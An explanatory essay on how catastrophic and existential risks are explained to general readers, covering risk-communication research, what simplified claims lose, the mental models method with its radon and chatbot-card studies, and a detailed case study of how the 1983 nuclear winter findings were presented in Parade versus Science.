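# Explaining catastrophic risks to general readers: how material is designed, checked for accuracy and simplified

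## What makes catastrophic risks hard to explain

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would do serious harm to humanity worldwide. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would qualify, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Existential risks are the global catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future, such as an asteroid impact that killed everyone.

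The terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" are recent, and their usage still varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the first in 2002. The second spread after *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together 25 experts on dangers from nuclear war to social collapse. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, reports that common definitions of existential risk include a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting world dictatorship, while the US Congress restricts the term to human extinction in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and a newspaper reader has even less information about what the phrase means.

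Scientists and writers have been explaining catastrophic risks to readers without specialist training in the subject since the atomic scientists' warnings after the Second World War. They now use popular books, magazine articles, animated videos, websites and official reports. Most of the tested advice comes from risk communication, the study of how to give people the information they need to make sound choices about a danger. Its practitioners developed their methods by working on storms, unsafe food and the side effects of drugs, and much of what they learned does not apply to catastrophic risks.

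### Why storm warnings and medicine leaflets are poor models

Storm forecasts and medicine leaflets both base their descriptions of risk on counts. The cone on an American hurricane map shows the probable track of the storm's center. Forecasters draw it using circles wide enough to contain two-thirds of their errors over the previous five years, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. For the Atlantic in 2026, that gives a radius of 39 nautical miles one day ahead and 200 miles five days ahead. For medicine leaflets, the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) recommends starting with the most frequent side effects and explaining each frequency term with a number. "Very common", for example, means more than 1 in 10 patients.

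Nobody can estimate the frequency of human extinction from past events, because if it had happened, no one would be here to count it. The record of lesser catastrophes is limited. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that wars and plagues have caused death on a global scale more than once, and craters give a rough count of asteroid strikes. But there has never been a full-scale nuclear war, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency.

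Estimates of these risks rely on expert judgment because counts of past events are missing, and the experts disagree. When Congress ordered a federal assessment of these threats in 2022, it asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It asked for separate estimates for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", in the words of the U.S. Code, and with their uncertainties. People can also agree on a probability and still dispute whether it is tolerable. Lay readers tend to want exact answers, and *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review for organizations that work on existential risk, lists this aversion to uncertainty among the standard obstacles.

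Catastrophic harm is also hard to explain because most readers have experienced nothing like it. The Commission's model sentence for a leaflet warns people with asthma that a medicine "may bring on an attack", and they know what an attack is. People on a hurricane coast have boarded up windows before, or know someone who has. Nobody has lived through the collapse of world agriculture, and the nearest images most readers have come from films. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that sensational science stories and Hollywood's versions of the end of the world might make it harder to persuade the public that real catastrophes could happen.

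A warning about a storm or a drug usually ends with an instruction. A reader of an article on supervolcanoes can vote, give money or, in a few cases, change career, but none of this visibly lowers her own danger the way throwing out contaminated eggs does. Officials, engineers and legislators control most of the ways to reduce the risk. *Best practices* draws a parallel with public health, where even a perfect vaccination campaign achieves nothing among people who cannot afford the vaccine, and a moralizing tone shifts the blame onto them.

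### Understanding, concern and action

A writer may want readers to understand a danger, to become concerned about it, or to act. In *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, Noel Brewer similarly separates sharing information, changing beliefs (including feeling at risk) and changing behavior. He thinks the choice should depend on whether experts know what people ought to do. They know that most adult women should be screened for cervical cancer. For men with a raised result on a prostate test, the evidence favors no one treatment, so the communicator should set out the risks and benefits and leave the decision to the patient. By that reasoning, most material on global catastrophes should also inform readers and leave decisions to them. *Best practices* adds that "inform people about AI risk" is too vague a goal to guide a writer,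 who needs to settle which people to inform and what decision the information is for.

People can share material widely without learning much from it. Researchers found in 2023 that Twitter users shared hurricane cones more often than graphics of official watches and warnings. The cone is based on five years of measured errors and designed so that the center of a storm should leave it about one time in three. Yet when a storm did leave the cone, "it was taking people by surprise," Robbie Berg of the National Hurricane Center said in PreventionWeb's account. If readers misjudge the cone even with those measurements behind it, they are unlikely to do better with a probability based on opinion.

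Concern can also rise without understanding. Brewer warns that merely mentioning a very small risk can lead people to overestimate the harm. A survey that asks how likely and how important people think a danger is, like the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), therefore measures concern but not comprehension. Readers' own sense of having understood is no better a guide, because lay readers trust science more, and rely more on their own judgment of it, when it is easy to understand. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

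Concern about a risk does not always lead to action. Julie Downs, in the same FDA guide, points out that a person who has noticed a warning must still understand what it asks, agree with it and be able to comply. Feeling at risk makes people somewhat more likely to protect themselves, but Brewer cites many well-designed campaigns that failed, and he credits seat-belt laws and tobacco taxes with achieving more than messages alone could. Downs also describes a message promoting breast-cancer screening that worked by making readers feel more susceptible to the disease, not by making the disease seem more severe. This is only one case from medicine, but it suggests that writers who dwell on how terrible a catastrophe would be may be trying to change the wrong belief.

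The most direct evidence that an explanation can achieve one aim without achieving another comes from a climate change experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. It then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-screening task in which each completed page paid for a real tree.

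The most effective intervention was different for belief, policy support and willingness to share. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3%, writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%, and a text that induced negative emotions raised willingness to share by 12.1%. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and these three appeared to reduce it. A team that judged the negative-emotion text only by sharing would have missed that apparent reduction.

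The interventions that lowered tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions showed a positive effect. The experiment did not test comprehension, so its results apply only to concern and action. Still, another analysis from the same project is consistent with the tree-planting result. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) found that liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but that the two groups did not differ significantly in the trees they planted.

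### What a simplified claim loses

Every explanation for general readers leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. An explanation is oversimplified when its omissions lead a careful reader to a conclusion the evidence does not support. This happens most often when it leaves out what a claim applies to, how probable it is, what it assumes or who disputes it.

Take an invented sentence from an imaginary journal article on volcanoes:

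Five modeling groups estimated how a magnitude-7 volcanic eruption in the tropics during the Northern Hemisphere's spring would affect northern Europe's next wheat harvest if farmers did not adapt their cropping. Three put the chance that the harvest would fail at about 20%, while the other two found only minor losses.

An editor who wants it shorter might go through these versions:

1. Without the disagreement: "If a magnitude-7 eruption struck the tropics in spring and farmers changed nothing, the next wheat harvest in northern Europe would have a one-in-five chance of failing."
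2. Without the likelihood: "If a magnitude-7 eruption struck the tropics in spring and farmers changed nothing, the next wheat harvest in northern Europe would fail."
3. Without the conditions: "A huge eruption would ruin the next wheat harvest in northern Europe."
4. Without the scope: "Volcanic eruptions destroy harvests."

The editor could defend each cut as saving space, but together the cuts turn a disputed one-in-five chance, for one crop in one region after one rare kind of eruption, into a generic statement, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity in it. Readers will supply their own quantity. Writing "could fail" in the second version would have been more cautious, but it still wouldn't have told readers whether the chance was one in five or one in a million.

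Readers can find it hard to separate how likely an outcome is from the conditions it depends on. The sentence "If the volcano erupts, there is a one in five chance that the harvest fails" doesn't give the chance of an eruption. A reader who forgets the "if" will think the harvest has a one in five chance of failing, when the true figure must be far smaller. This mistake is especially easy to make with catastrophes, because their likelihood often comes from multiplying one small probability by another.

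Plain wording need not cause any of these losses: "A huge spring eruption in the tropics might ruin northern Europe's next wheat harvest if farmers changed nothing. Some researchers put the chance at one in five; others expect little damage." A twelve-year-old could follow this version, which keeps all four elements but is not much shorter than the original. Removing the technical vocabulary did almost no harm, and the problems began only when the editor wanted fewer words.

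### Kinds of check

Five kinds of check can find such losses, along with plain errors of fact.

| Check | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own sourcing | Wrong figures, half-remembered claims | Misreadings of which the author is unaware |
| In-house fact-checking | Statements that differ from their sources | Faults in the sources; true sentences that mislead together |
| Outside experts | Misread science, missing conditions and disputes | What lay readers will make of the wording; errors the chosen experts share |
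| Reader tests | Confusing passages, wrong conclusions | False statements that readers understand perfectly |
| Review after publication | Errors that everyone missed earlier | Nothing in time for the first readers |

Fact-checkers and outside experts review a text before publication, while the author can still change it. Outside experts carry the most prestige, but their expertise may be the wrong kind for this subject. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this argument in criticizing two papers in which physicists assessed whether collider experiments could cause a disaster. It argues that scientists who know a hazard well cannot necessarily be relied on to interpret what their science implies for risk, or to ask what chance of a global catastrophe would be acceptable. A volcanologist, for example, might approve every word about the eruption in the invented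 sentence but have no view on the wheat.

Reader tests are rarer in publishing than in pharmacy. European law requires medicine leaflets to reflect consultations with the patients they are for. *Making leaflets clearer* reports that the official pass mark requires nine in ten test readers to find a given piece of information, and nine in ten of those to show that they understand it. In a group of twenty, sixteen must do both. This is a stricter test than a readability formula, which scores the text without testing it on readers. The publisher of a book on human extinction faces no such rule, but a writer with no budget can ask a few people to think aloud as they read a draft. A writer with more time can use the mental models method, which compares what readers already believe with what experts know.

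Review after publication can draw on far more expertise than any publisher could hire, and it can be the harshest of the five kinds of review. But it comes after the first version is public, and the people who read that version may never see the correction. *Best practices* calls communication irreversible because correcting a mistaken message takes extra work and removing it from the public record is nearly impossible.

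## Designing from what readers already believe: the mental models method

Readers usually have some picture of how a danger works before they open a text about it. Psychologists call this a mental model. It can combine sound facts with false assumptions, and a writer who doesn't know about the assumptions can easily leave them in place. In the 1990s Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way of designing texts around these models, starting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Their basic rule, given in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of their 2002 handbook, is that a message must concentrate on what people need to know but do not already know. They add that risk messages break this rule remarkably often.

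### The five steps

1. Experts on the hazard draw an influence diagram. Each node is a factor that affects the outcome. An arrow joins two nodes when knowing one should change a prediction about the other, as knowing a patient's age changes the chance of severe COVID-19.
2. Researchers interview lay people with open questions, let them talk in their own words, and compare what they say with the diagram.
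3. A survey of a larger group measures how common each belief is.
4. Writers draft a text to close the gaps that matter for the decisions readers face.
5. Experts check the draft, and people from the intended audience read it. The writers revise it and test it again.

The interviews come before the survey because experts who write a questionnaire from their own knowledge can ask only about mistakes they have already thought of. Morgan and colleagues note in *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, another chapter of the handbook, that interviews typically turn up many more misconceptions than a text of modest length can address. The survey then helps the writers choose which ones to cover.

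The comparison can also show what the experts' diagram leaves out. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a study in Kenya, where farmers had refused to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, although doing so could have reduced foodborne illness. The experts did not know that shoppers avoided disinfected carcasses because they feared the chemicals. When the team finds a missing factor, it adds the factor to the diagram and, if necessary, recruits a scientist who understands it.

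The cheapest way to test a draft is to have people think aloud as they read it. According to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, this can reveal passages that readers found unclear or interpreted differently than the experts intended. It can also show what readers looked for and did not find, which checking the existing sentences would miss.

### Radon in the home

The group's best-known early application was to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and is a leading cause of lung cancer. Half of any quantity of radon decays in under four days, so a house becomes safe soon after someone stops more from getting in. But many of the people the researchers interviewed thought of radon as a long-lasting contaminant, like the waste at sites the US government cleans up under its Superfund program.

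A householder who mistakenly thinks radon contaminates a house permanently has little reason to pay for a test, because a bad result would bring only worry and a lower sale price. More information about lung cancer would not help her, and a leaflet that called radon "radioactive" without saying how fast it decays might confirm her fears, even if every statement in it were true.

Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *Designing Risk Communications*, used the method to design two radon brochures. According to a later review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, the two covered the subject no better than seven other brochures but were better structured than all seven. A reviewer who only checked which topics were covered would have missed this difference.

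Ann Bostrom, Atman and colleagues then tested the two brochures against an existing one in *Evaluating Risk Communications* (1994). They randomly assigned undergraduates to read one of the brochures or do an unrelated task. The students took a 58-item true-or-false test and a seven-item multiple-choice test, and answered recall and problem-solving questions. On the true-or-false items they could also answer "maybe true", "maybe false" or "don't know", which let the researchers distinguish a firm misconception from a guess. Readers also commented on the text in think-aloud sessions. According to the review, the new brochures did better on both knowledge and readers' comments.

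The result is encouraging, but the participants were students rather than homeowners who have to decide whether to test, and the researchers who wrote the brochures also wrote the questions. If a question covers something that only one brochure mentions, that brochure's readers have an advantage, but this is little evidence that the brochure explains things better.

Two other radon experiments, which did not test the mental models method, show how much the results depend on what researchers measure. *Communicating radon risk effectively* reports a test in which 2,300 homeowners received one of four experimental booklets, an official guide or a one-page fact sheet. The researchers measured what people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their home, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide what to do. The fact sheet did poorly on all three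 measures, and no booklet was clearly best on all three. In *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2023), an experiment with 1,700 adults, information strengthened the belief that exposure would do harm but did not change how likely people thought they were to be exposed.

Researchers in the homeowner study could compare each reader's sense of risk with a measurement from her own house, an advantage that nobody writing about human extinction can have.

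### How strong the evidence is

Researchers have often used the early steps of the method but seldom completed it. The review, based on a literature search in February 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 that designed a text and tested it. All 12 reported a benefit on at least one measure, but only five randomly assigned readers, and only four tested the text on its intended readers. Researchers may also have left unsuccessful tests unpublished.

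The two studies with the strongest designs were randomized trials that followed participants for months. Neither found that material designed with the mental models method improved knowledge significantly more than the comparison text. One compared two brochures on contraception for young women in Germany and found no advantage in attitudes or intentions either. The other, led by Julie Downs, gave adolescent girls in the United States a video, book or brochure about sexually transmitted diseases. The girls who got the book or brochure were twice as likely as the video group to be diagnosed with such a disease later. Researchers who tested only knowledge would have missed this difference. The book contained the same information as the video, so the format may explain it.

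Of the 12 studies, the one closest to catastrophic risk concerned nuclear power sources in spacecraft, a danger that readers can do almost nothing about personally. Members of a nature society who read the brochure based on the mental models method knew more than the comparison groups, but their attitudes did not differ significantly. That is a respectable result if the brochure was meant to inform, but a failure if it was meant to win support or raise alarm.

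### What experts can check and what readers must show

The handbook *Risk Communication* by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues treats technical review by experts and evaluation with readers as separate tasks. Even when experts can vouch for every statement in a passage, their assurance that it is clear is weak evidence that newcomers will understand it, because experts supply missing context without noticing. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff cite a robust finding that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds differ more.

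Both the expert review and the reader testing have to happen more than once. Rewording a sentence that test readers found hard may make it false, so experts should check the new wording. If they add a qualification, someone should test whether readers can still follow the sentence.

Readers can draw mistaken conclusions even from material based on scholarly sources. For an experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used two published classifications to make cards about the risks of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each card named a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. One reader saw a chatbot refer to a user's age and inferred that "it's collecting data unknowingly". Another took an example about privacy to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. The researchers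 had intended neither conclusion and learned of both only because they had asked readers to write down their thoughts.

### Tests of explanations of AI

The experiment mainly tested whether fuller warnings change how people judge chatbots as a source of health information. The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below a chatbot window. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or in health. Two of these groups also read cards explaining the mechanisms behind the risks, such as how a model generates text by probability. Everyone then saw the same five conversations on health topics.

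| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 with the usual line, 2.73 with cards |
| Confidence in deciding when to use one (1 to 5) | 3.97 with the usual line, 3.85 with cards; no significant difference |
| Health cards compared with general cards | Trust significantly lower (by about a quarter of a standard deviation) |
| Adding the mechanism cards | Trust slightly lower, but the difference missed significance (p = 0.07) |

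The cards made people more wary but no surer of when to be wary. Many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. In an exploratory analysis, confidence rose only among people who had already done well on a two-question test of AI knowledge, and it fell among those who least enjoy effortful thinking. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but had no detectable effect on that preference when they wanted companionship.

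The weak effect of the mechanism cards is better evidence about what happens when writers skip interviews with lay people than about the mental models method itself. The method relies on explaining how a hazard arises, but Zhou and colleagues did not first ask lay people how they thought chatbots worked and then build the cards around the answers. They took their content from classifications written for researchers and deliberately kept the original language.

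Metaphors are difficult to fact-check because a comparison can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same account of how models learn from data. They differed in only one section, which presented the models as machines, by explaining how they produce text; as tools, by describing the tasks they suit; or as companions with intentions of their own.

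In November 2024 the researchers showed 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing either one of the videos or no video. The participants then rated how far they thought language models had 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video attributed these capacities to the models more strongly than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs, though they affected other attitudes, such as trust. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, replicated the finding. In that study the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

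Writers who warn about AI often say that a system "wants" or "decides" something, and experts may accept these verbs as shorthand. Chen and colleagues' result is a good reason to ask test readers what they think the verbs mean. It doesn't show that such wording misleads anyone, because the study tested a whole section of a video rather than single verbs.

Format can matter as much as wording. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a card that sets out the purpose, benefits and risks of a particular use of AI, and measures to reduce those risks. In a test, 235 people read either the card or a full impact assessment report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the proposed system. They included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. In all three groups, people with the card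 finished faster and wrote better emails than those with the report.

The card did well where the radon fact sheet had failed, so brevity alone explains neither result. The comparison also favored the card, because the alternative was a long technical report, which is a poor text for lay readers. Bogucka and colleagues had planned the card with 12 people in focus groups, only four of whom represented the general public, and they recruited these through a company mailing list and personal referrals. They asked participants what the card should contain and how it should look. In mental models interviews, they would have asked how participants thought an AI system might cause harm, and might have found misconceptions that nobody would think to mention when asked about the card's design.

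### When experts dispute the diagram

All five steps depend on the experts' diagram. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* points out that the method assumes this diagram is more accurate than the public's understanding. That assumption is safe for radon, because physicists agree on how the gas behaves. It can also hold for a global danger such as climate change, which is one of the handbook's case studies.

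Writers who explain how advanced AI might cause human extinction, such as those at the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, have no such diagram to start from. Experts disagree about how strong the links between nodes are and about which nodes belong in the diagram, for example whether a system would come to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Even for ordinary chatbots, Zhou and colleagues write that nobody can reliably say how often a prompt leads to harm, or by what path. A team that recruited its experts from one side of the extinction dispute would classify the other side's opinions as misconceptions, and its text would "correct" readers for agreeing with qualified people.

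Part of the method can still work when experts disagree. They could draw the links they agree on and mark the rest as disputed, or each side could draw its own diagram. Readers then also need to know about the dispute. Researchers can't give a true-or-false test on the disputed links without an agreed answer key, but they can ask readers what the text claims, which conditions it attaches to those claims and who rejects them. If someone finishes a fair account of a divided field believing that the experts agree, the text has misled her, whichever side turns out to be right.

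## Nuclear winter, 1983: the public heard before the paper appeared

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill much of the Earth after a nuclear war. Most experts agree on the chain of causes but disagree about how strong each link is. The American public first read about the idea in October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The scientific paper followed in December.

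### From burning cities to failed harvests

1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities and to the fuel stored in them.
2. The fires give off smoke that contains soot.
3. Heat carries the soot upward. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
4. Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the heat radiated by the ground escape, which Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists, call an inverse greenhouse effect. The surface cools.
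5. Crops fail in the cold and dark, and people go hungry even in countries that took no part in the war.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks described the smoke problem in 1982, but they did not estimate how far temperatures would fall. *Nuclear Winter* (1983) gave the first estimates. Its five authors were Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the study is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Several of them had studied the cooling effect of dust on Mars and after volcanic eruptions.

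The baseline war in *Nuclear winter* had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Only a fifth of that yield fell on urban and industrial targets, which produced about 60% of the smoke. According to the paper's abstract, many simulated wars of several thousand megatons could cut average daylight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over major city centers could keep land below freezing for months.

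These figures came from a very simple model. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds or oceans and with the smoke spread instantly and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers estimated that oceans would reduce the temperature drop by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts.

The 100-megaton case also used different assumptions about fire. Levi and Rothman found that TTAPS had doubled the fuel per unit area, doubled the share of each city that counted as its center, and more than doubled the fraction of burned material that became lasting smoke. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke from city centers as the baseline assumptions would have. They estimated that such an attack would burn a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

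### What Parade told its readers

Nearly 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Sagan's *Parade* article came out in October, and a conference in Washington presented the results on October 31 and November 1. *Science* published the paper on December 23. The news coverage was partly due to luck. According to one account quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), reporters came back from the American invasion of Grenada short of news because coverage had been restricted, and took up nuclear winter instead.

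*Nuclear Winter*, Sagan's (1983) *Parade* article, can be compared with the paper's abstract on the four things most often lost when claims are simplified.

| | Abstract in *Science* | *Parade* |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many simulated wars; −15°C to −25°C | One baseline war; −25°C |
| Likelihood | The threshold "may be very low" | The threshold "is very low" |
| Conditions | 100 megatons "over major urban centers"; silent on the extra smoke | 100 megatons in "airbursts over cities"; silent on the extra smoke |
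| Disagreement | Not mentioned | Only "arguments on points of detail" |

*Parade* explained the conditions better than its reputation suggests, since it said that the 100-megaton attack had to hit cities, but it was weaker on how scientists disagreed. Some scientists at the Washington conference thought the model exaggerated the effects, according to *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, a Johns Hopkins University report by Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019). Most participants agreed that a nuclear war would cool the planet, but the critics disputed how severe the cooling would be. Sagan nevertheless described the agreed conclusion as months of "subfreezing temperatures in a twilit radioactive gloom".

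The two texts also end differently. The abstract warns of "a serious threat to human survivors", while Sagan writes of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He attributes the biological conclusions to "many biologists". The *Parade* article does not mention that the companion paper in *Science*, which Sagan co-wrote with biologists led by Paul Ehrlich, used a war of 10,000 megatons as its reference case, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline.

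Sagan admitted that the team might have "left something important out" and that the real effects might be milder. He then argued that scientists had usually underestimated the effects of nuclear weapons, so a worse outcome was at least as likely. That was a reasonable argument, but he gave readers no range to go with the −25°C figure.

Sagan included much more of the uncertainty in another article for lay readers that winter, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He set out five different wars in a table and explained that the model ignored sideways movement of smoke. He estimated that air circulation might reduce a 40°C drop to 30°C, but left this correction out of the rest of the discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". He thanked more than 30 people for discussions or reviews of a draft, including Edward Teller, who soon became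 a leading critic of the hypothesis. In *Parade* he mentioned only that more than 100 scientists had scrutinized the results, which does not show that anyone outside the team had checked the article's wording.

Like popular magazines, NASA's catalog entry for the paper by Turco and colleagues left out qualifications. It states that "only 100 Mtons would be sufficient" for months of freezing, without mentioning cities, and that humans "may not survive".

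Waiting for the journal would have let reporters and other scientists compare the article with the methods behind it. But a delay of two months would not have settled how cold a nuclear winter would be, because the paper relied on the same model without oceans and researchers were still developing better ones.

### "Nuclear autumn" and the replies

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that TTAPS had overstated the cooling. Their view became known as "nuclear autumn", though Schoch-Spana and colleagues note that the two men still expected significant effects on the climate. Two years earlier both had helped write *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, which used a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall well below freezing within days in any season. That result assumed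 that thick smoke stayed in place for one to three weeks.

"Autumn" is also a misleading word because it suggests mild weather, when crops can fail long before the ground freezes. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that a drop of 12°C to 15°C would by itself eliminate American wheat and corn production, and that cooling of only 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. Thompson and Schneider did not support reading "autumn" to mean that the danger had passed.

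Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Ehrlich's team said openly that it wanted to impress decision-makers with how serious the long-term effects could be, and fellow scientists called the focus on worst cases manipulative. The worst-case climate article "The Uninhabitable Earth" met a similar objection in 2017. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, which he wrote before *Science* published either paper, Sagan had argued that a nuclear war would be very hard to contain once it had begun, so any serious study had to emphasize large exchanges. An international assessment by SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, considered both worst-case and most-probable analyses relevant because the uncertainties were so large.

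In 1990, the TTAPS team reassessed its own figures in *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues). The team reported that later corrections had largely canceled one another out, leaving "relatively minor changes" in the predicted effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a commentary sympathetic to the university scientists, says that the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general idea of catastrophic cooling.

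### Scientist and advocate

Sagan also told readers of *Foreign Affairs* that the findings led to an "apparently inescapable conclusion" that the nuclear powers must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size. The US Defense Department disagreed in a 1985 report to Congress, which Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) quote at length in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*. The department agreed that climatic effects made it more important to prevent nuclear war, but it would not relax deterrence and count on fear of those effects to restrain Soviet leaders. People who accept the same temperature forecast can still disagree about arms policy, because the right policy also depends on how governments behave.

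Some scientists interviewed by Schoch-Spana and colleagues thought Sagan's politics had damaged the message. One said that having him as its public face "automatically made people suspect it". But scientists who kept quiet were not necessarily neutral either. One informant said the Defense Nuclear Agency had withdrawn a grant because the research supported nuclear winter theory. Another, who worked on contract for NASA, recalled that an official phoned him the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his findings.

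Teller, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross points out that many Livermore critics stood to gain from higher spending on nuclear weapons. These interests are good reasons to check both sides' results, but they are not evidence of how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A writer promoting a policy can at least state it separately from the finding, so that readers can accept one and reject the other.

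### Where the science stands

Research picked up again in 2007 with studies of a possible war between India and Pakistan. Most found that even a regional war would have worldwide effects, but a study from Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, found that these would be negligible. Scouras and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, conclude that the science remains unresolved.

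The most recent major assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Congress ordered it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, funded it. The committee reviewed existing research but ran no models of its own, and its assignment excluded radioactive fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles could support. It proposed four scenarios for future modeling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations.

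As Ross reads the report, studies largely agree that large amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling. They disagree on whether that much soot would get there. The National Academies identify fires and their emissions as one of the least certain parts of the chain, partly because nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain or how rubble burns. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

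A short account for lay readers could therefore say: "A large nuclear war could cause severe cooling around the world if enough soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere. Scientists disagree about whether it would."

### Advice from people who gave the warnings

These memories of the 1980s come from a Johns Hopkins report meant to help experts warn about biological catastrophes, such as an extremely severe pandemic. In 2017 Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about what such a catastrophe might be and how to discuss it persuasively. In 2018 they interviewed people who had helped bring three earlier dangers to public attention: seven for nuclear winter, seven for bioterrorism and six for climate change.

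The report advises scientists to publish in several peer-reviewed journals before going to the public and to be open about their political beliefs. It says they need a "scientific quorum" rather than complete consensus. It also advises them to avoid extreme cases, which may leave people feeling helpless, and to present the danger as "grave yet tractable". One bioterrorism expert called his version of this approach "hurt 'em and heal 'em", which meant frightening the audience and then giving it something to do.

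This advice rests mainly on what the messengers remember, because the project tested no messages on readers. Their recollections of nuclear winter also differ. One informant remembered a chill among delegates at the United Nations in 1989 when they learned that a superpower war could harm their own countries. Another thought the public reacted more strongly to the prospect of instant death in a firestorm than to that of a later famine. According to the report, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cited nuclear winter in 1988 as an influence on his arms policy, so the extreme version may have had a political effect even if it cost its authors credibility.

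The recommendation to offer solutions has better support from psychology, since people rarely act on a danger they think they cannot affect. But it worsens the conflict between being a scientist and being an advocate. For nuclear winter, the proposed solution was disarmament, and the scientists who recommended it lost their standing as neutral observers. Calling a risk tractable is also a factual claim that needs evidence. A writer can truthfully say that fewer burning cities would mean less smoke, but she would need to know how much smoke causes a nuclear winter before promising that a particular arms treaty would rule one out.

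### When a moderate scenario misleads

The committee behind the 2025 study wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. One of its reasons was that stockpiles have shrunk, which would justify smaller scenarios whatever their effect on readers' feelings. The Johns Hopkins advice to avoid extremes, by contrast, is partly about those feelings. A scenario chosen for that reason can mislead readers who take it for the most likely or worst possible outcome.

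Suppose, with invented figures, that a war would have a nine in ten chance of causing a famine that killed 10 million people and a one in ten chance of causing one that killed 2 billion. The expected number of deaths is 9 million plus 200 million, or 209 million. An article that described only the smaller famine would be right about the most likely outcome, but it would omit the one that accounts for more than 95% of the expected deaths, and readers would underestimate how much the danger matters.

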